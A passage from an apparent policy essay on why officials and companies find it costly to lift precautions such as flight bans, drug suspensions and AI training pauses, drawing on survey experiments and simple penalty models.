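But renewing a restriction may also carry a penalty, because the airlines will complain again and reporters will ask why the ban is still necessary. If the penalty for renewal is 6, the official will let the restriction lapse whenever the chance of danger is below 16%. The expiry date then replaces a bias towards keeping precautions with an equally large bias towards dropping them. A company that knows the date may also wait for it to pass instead of spending money to make its product safe.

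The lapse of the volcano notice at Long Valley is weak evidence that expiry dates make precautions easier to lift, because residents had never wanted the notice.

### Letting somebody else decide

An official can promise to lift a restriction when an outside body certifies that doing so is safe. Lifting it is then not just the official's change of mind, and the outside body shares the blame if the decision turns out badly.

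The best experimental evidence comes from international relations. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, surveyed people in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Their results suggest that Chinese leaders could back down more easily by accepting United Nations mediation, while American military threats could make the public more hostile and prevent the leaders from backing down. Outside involvement may therefore help only when it doesn't look like coercion. A regulator who reopens a market on the advice of independent scientists will probably face less backlash than one who does so after a company threatens to sue.

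Willingness to be vaccinated appeared to recover after the European Medicines Agency's press conference in March 2021, which also suggests that an outside body can help. National governments had imposed the suspensions, so the agency was well placed to reassure people without reversing a decision of its own. A body that had recommended a restriction would have its own reputation to protect when deciding whether to end it.

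Outside bodies have biases too. Suppose a safety board is blamed for any accident but rarely hears from stranded passengers, so it counts only half the harm a restriction causes. It will keep the restriction until the chance of danger falls below 5%, which makes it almost as cautious as the official with a reversal cost of 6. If the official chooses the board's members, the board can instead be too willing to lift restrictions, and its certificate may be very weak evidence of safety.

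### Publishing the evidence

During the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities often changed their advice without explaining why. According to *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, they did not always give candid reasons for the changes, and this sometimes made their messages seem untruthful and inconsistent. One participant in *Canadian public perceptions and experiences with information during the COVID-19 pandemic* complained that officials had first discouraged masks and then encouraged them, with "no explanation as to why". Interviews like these can't show how much an explanation would have helped.

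The evidence available when a restriction was imposed may matter as much as the evidence that came later. As in the example of competent and ordinary regulators, lifting a restriction after a false alarm needn't damage a regulator's reputation if observers can see that the early signs were alarming. Regulators should therefore publish those signs when they impose the restriction, because people may suspect that signs published later were chosen to excuse a reversal.

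A published reason can also protect someone who doesn't deserve it. *Justifying dissent* studies people who express unpopular opinions, such as liberals who oppose defunding the police. In its theoretical model, a publicly available rationale makes it harder for an audience to tell whether the speaker holds extreme beliefs. This reduces the social punishment for speaking, so more people speak. An official who has given in to a company could use a scientific report in much the same way, because observers can't tell whether the report or the company changed the official's mind.

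Publishing data that outsiders can check is more useful than publishing a summary, because the official's private motive matters much less if independent scientists would have reached the same conclusion from the data. Drug regulators often can't publish the data because it belongs to a company.

### When the first decision was a matter of principle

The reason an official gives at the start can limit how much a later explanation achieves. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) examines leaders who changed their minds after taking either a moral or a practical position. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of the paper's 15 studies. Nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and later reversed it. The politician had justified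 the original position either as "a matter of justice" or by the cost of changing government systems.

Participants judged the politicians who had started from a moral position to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even people who agreed with the new position thought them hypocritical. Across all 15 studies, with nearly 6,000 participants, the effect was modest but well supported.

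Explaining a change of position helped politicians only a little. When a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, had changed the politician's mind, people found the change more courageous but still hypocritical. Adams, writing for Kreps's university, adds that explanations based on circumstances beyond the leader's control also helped, but less. In the studies that tested them, practical reasons for abandoning a moral position led people to judge the leader more harshly.

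Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from pandering. That criticism seems fair when a study asks people to judge a stranger from a short story. People have more evidence about a regulator with a long public record, which may help or hurt the regulator.

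The research suggests that officials should avoid moral language when they announce a precaution they may soon have to lift. "We will never gamble with passengers' lives" is harder to retreat from than "we need a week of engine tests". This is particularly awkward for AI companies, which often present their safety promises as a matter of responsibility to humanity. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training and cited competition, it gave a practical reason for abandoning what many people had taken to be a moral commitment, which is about the worst combination according to Kreps and colleagues' findings.

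### Lifting a restriction in steps

A regulator can lift part of a restriction and wait for evidence before lifting the rest, or it can lift part and stop there, as the FDA did at first with the drugs Lotronex and Tysabri. With each step, the regulator admits a smaller mistake than it would by reversing the whole decision, and fewer people suffer if the step goes badly.

*Backing up, not backing down* (2019) examines a similar choice for leaders who have threatened military force. Instead of doing nothing, they can "back up" to a milder policy such as sanctions. Quek and Johnston's survey suggests that this works, since threatening economic sanctions against Japan also made it more acceptable for Chinese leaders to back down.

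Lifting a precaution in steps reduces the official's total penalty only if observers pay less attention to small changes. Lifting it all at once for a penalty of 6 brings a smaller total penalty than lifting it in four steps that each make headlines and bring a penalty of 2. Steps can also leave part of a needless restriction in place. The people who need a drug most will usually get it back first, and they also campaigned hardest for its return. Once they are satisfied, the regulator may hear very little from everyone else.

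### When lifting is too easy

A precaution that can be lifted without penalty doesn't commit anyone to keeping it. If companies under a restriction know the regulator can give way without embarrassment, they have more reason to lobby against it and less reason to fix the problem. Rivals are also less likely to join an AI company's halt if they expect the company to resume as soon as it loses customers. The leaders in Fearon's account tie their hands because a threat they could abandon without penalty would convince nobody. Even a conscientious official might want some penalty for lifting a restriction, as protection against giving in later.

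This objection is right about pressure, but punishing officials heavily every time they lift a restriction is a poor remedy. The punishment should be light when they have good evidence for lifting it and heavy when they have none. Fixing the conditions for lifting in advance can achieve this, because it gives observers a way to tell the two cases apart.

Suppose again that a restriction has one period left, costs the public 10, and prevents a harm of 100 if the product is dangerous. The product has a 2% chance of being dangerous if it passes a test and a 20% chance if it fails. The official should therefore lift the restriction after a pass and keep it after a fail. But lobbying can make the restriction seem to cost 30.

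| Penalty for lifting | Official under pressure | Official not under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lifts after either result | Lifts only after a pass |
| 20 after either result | Lifts only after a pass | Never lifts |
| 40 after either result | Never lifts | Never lifts |
| 2 after a pass, 40 after a fail | Lifts only after a pass | Lifts only after a pass |

A penalty of 20 for lifting the restriction, whether after a pass or a fail, leads the official under pressure to the right decisions, but only because it happens to match the pressure. The same penalty stops the other official from lifting the restriction at all. If the penalty is 2 after a pass and 40 after a fail, both officials decide correctly.

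The lower penalty also makes officials more willing to impose precautions. In the earlier model with ten periods left after the truth comes out, an official who expects to lose 2 by lifting a false alarm imposes a restriction when the chance of danger is above 12%, while one who expects to lose 40 does so only when it is above 36%. The penalty for lifting without evidence doesn't affect this choice, because an official who knows that the danger is real keeps the restriction anyway.

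All of this depends on observers knowing whether the product passed. If only the official judges the result, one who is under pressure can announce a pass after a fail. If outsiders discover the deception one time in five, the expected penalty for lifting the restriction after a fail drops from 40 to 9.6, and the official under pressure lifts it.

Self-judged conditions also hurt honest officials, because observers who can't tell a real pass from an invented one will be suspicious of both. If their suspicion raises the penalty after a real pass from 2 to 10, the official who is not under pressure will keep a needless restriction. Vague conditions can make some officials lift restrictions too early and others too late.

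Anthropic will judge for itself whether to start training its next model in January, since it may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The aims Rojas reports don't include a result that outsiders could check. A firmer condition would be to start training only after an outside team has tried for a month to steal the weights and failed.

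Even with a clear condition, someone has to impose the higher penalty when an official or company breaks it. The public may not do this reliably, because saying a retreat was "in America's interest" reduced the penalty in the experiment by Evers and colleagues. A company could instead deposit money with an outside body and forfeit it if it resumes too early. A legislature could require a regulator to get a committee's consent before lifting a ban whose conditions haven't been met. The committee would also help if the original condition was a bad one, as with the ash that blew out to sea.

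### Do decision-makers expect too much punishment?

If officials overestimate the penalty for lifting a precaution, correcting their expectations could help even if the public doesn't change. The closest evidence comes from ordinary supporters of American political parties. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) ran ten studies with 4,535 participants in total. On average, people expected fellow party members to treat them 0.87 standard deviations more harshly for departing from the party's view than party members said they would treat someone who did.

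The table gives the results of three of the studies on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more rejection.

| Participants | Change of mind | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people who answered a survey | Imagined switching sides on abortion, immigration or guns | 3.95 | 2.59 |
| 278 people who had chatted online in pairs | Agreeing slightly less with the party's view | 3.14 | 2.02 |
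| 620 people who had really changed their minds | Moving away from the party's view on one issue | 3.61 | 2.36 |

In the second study, Spelman and colleagues tested whether people were as tolerant as they claimed. Participants believed they were about to do a task together for a bonus, and could ask for a different partner. About 19% expected their partner to drop them, but only 8% of partners did. The bonus was ten cents, so a tolerant choice cost very little.

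In the third study, participants predicted rejection more accurately after listing three things they had done to support their party than after listing three things they had done against it. Both groups were too pessimistic, expecting rejection of 3.33 and 3.87 respectively when the actual figure was 2.36. No group made predictions without doing one of the exercises, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from reassuring the first group and how much from worrying the second.

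These results may not apply to officials and companies. Spelman and colleagues attribute much of people's overestimation of rejection to a fear of seeming disloyal. The overestimate was smaller on topics that didn't divide the parties, at 0.81 points in one study, compared with 1.81 on partisan topics. Lifting a drug suspension isn't usually a test of loyalty, although a company may look disloyal to the safety advocates who had supported it if it resumes work on a dangerous model.

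The participants were also mostly judging strangers, one at a time, with almost nothing at stake. An official faces journalists, lawyers and ministers, a few of whom can end a career even if the average person hardly cares. Officials may therefore be right to fear a severe penalty even if the public is as mild as the surveys suggest. Officials and companies also have more experience of public criticism than most people. That could make their expectations more accurate, or less accurate because they seldom hear from people who are content with a decision.

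Researchers could test this directly by asking regulators to predict how the public would rate a minister who lifts a ban, and then surveying the public. If the regulators were too pessimistic, telling them so could make a large difference. In the model with ten periods left, an official who learned that the penalty was 25 instead of 50 would lower the starting threshold from 40% to 28%. But the same news would make it easier for a company to talk the official into lifting the restriction too early, because even an exaggerated fear of the public gives the official a reason to resist pressure.
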